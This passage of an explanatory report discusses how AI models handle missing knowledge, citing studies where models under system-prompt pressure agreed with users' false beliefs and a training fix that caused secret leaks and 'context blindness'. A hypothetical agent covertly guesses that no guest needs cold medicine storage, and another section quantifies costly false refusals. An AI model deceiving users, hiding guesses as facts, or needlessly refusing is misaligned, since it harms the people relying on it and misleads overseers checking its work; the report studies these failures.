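*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that teaching safety refusals before admissions of ignorance substantially reduced general ability and the number of correct answers, while the reverse order preserved both.

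### What honesty training can cost

If redirects make a model less honest, a developer might try to correct this with honesty training, but that can also spread too far. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) studied two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, QwQ-32B and a version of DeepSeek-R1. Both often agreed with a user's false belief when the system prompt told them to please the user, even though they answered correctly without that instruction.

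A simple remedy is to record the model's honest answer without the instruction, then train the model to give the same answer when the instruction is present. This nearly eliminated the deception, but the models also often gave away secrets, such as a surprise that a prompt had asked them to help keep.

| Measure | Original | Simple remedy | Revised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ: deceptive answers | 66.6% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
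| QwQ: secrets kept, of 30 | 27 | 2 | 28 |
| QwQ: system instructions followed | 94.2% | 74.8% | 93.6% |
| R1: deceptive answers | 50.4% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| R1: secrets kept, of 30 | 28 | 2 | 25 |
| R1: system instructions followed | 82.4% | 54.8% | 81.4% |

The models had written the honest answers without seeing the system prompt, so training on those answers taught them to ignore it, which Tang and Khanna call context blindness. The models hadn't learned that secrets are dishonest. QwQ's compliance with an instruction never to use commas fell from 100% to 20%. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed, because those tests have no system prompt.

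The revised method makes two changes. The reasoning in each training answer now begins by acknowledging the pressure and deciding not to give in. The training also includes harmless uses of system prompts, such as secrets to keep and characters to play. With only the first change, QwQ kept 9 of the 30 secrets. With only the second, it kept 26, but its reasoning mentioned the user in only 40% of cases, which would make the pressure harder for someone monitoring the model to see.

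Context blindness would be a particular problem if developers used the system prompt to tell the model about a removed domain, because the model might ignore that notice too and go back to guessing.

### One medical step in a long task

Both habits matter more when a model works as an agent, carrying out a long task in which each step builds on earlier ones. Suppose that a charity asks an agent to organise a walking holiday for 20 older people. The agent's model has had medicine removed. Its plan is:

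1. Read the registration forms.
2. Book the coach.
3. List the guests whose medicines must stay cold.
4. Choose hotel rooms, with fridges where guests need them.
5. Order cool boxes for the walks.
6. Write to the guests about what to pack.

Only step 3 is medical. If the agent abstains, it can tell the organiser, "I can't tell which of these medicines need to stay cold, because my developers left medicine out of my training. Here is the list for a pharmacist." The coach is already booked, and the agent leaves the remaining steps until it gets an answer.

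If the agent redirects covertly instead, it might write "No guests need cold storage" in its notes, although one of them takes insulin. In step 4, it treats that line as fact and books rooms without fridges. In step 5, it orders no cool boxes, and in step 6 it tells the guests they needn't make any arrangements for their medicines. An organiser who checks the work will find that the bookings, the order and the letter agree, which looks like confirmation even though all three rest on the same guess.

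The choice can be put as a formula. Let q be the chance that the guess is right, k the number of later steps that depend on it, and r the cost of redoing each one. Let u be the chance that nobody notices the error in time, H the harm if so, and w the cost of waiting for an answer. Stopping is better if

$$(1-q)(kr+uH)>w$$

This example uses invented numbers: q is 25%, u is 50%, H is $5,000, w is $50, and there are three dependent steps at $100 each. Guessing then costs $2,100 on average, and the guess would have to be right more than 98% of the time to be worth making.

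An open redirect is a reasonable compromise if nobody is available to answer. The agent could assume that every guest needs a fridge, mark this as an assumption and carry on. But it has to keep the assumption marked in later steps. If it records only "20 rooms with fridges booked" at step 4, it can't tell at step 5 that the need for fridges was an assumption, and the open redirect has become a covert one.

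False refusals also add up over a long task. An agent that wrongly stopped at 1.16% of steps, Chen and colleagues' false refusal rate, would interrupt about 44% of 50-step tasks if the errors were independent. At $50 per interruption, false stops would cost an average of $29 per task. A justified stop saves $2,050 in this example, so flagging would recover its cost only if at least one task in about 70 contained a medical step. The agent can lower the cost of each stop by continuing with any steps that don't depend on the missing answer.
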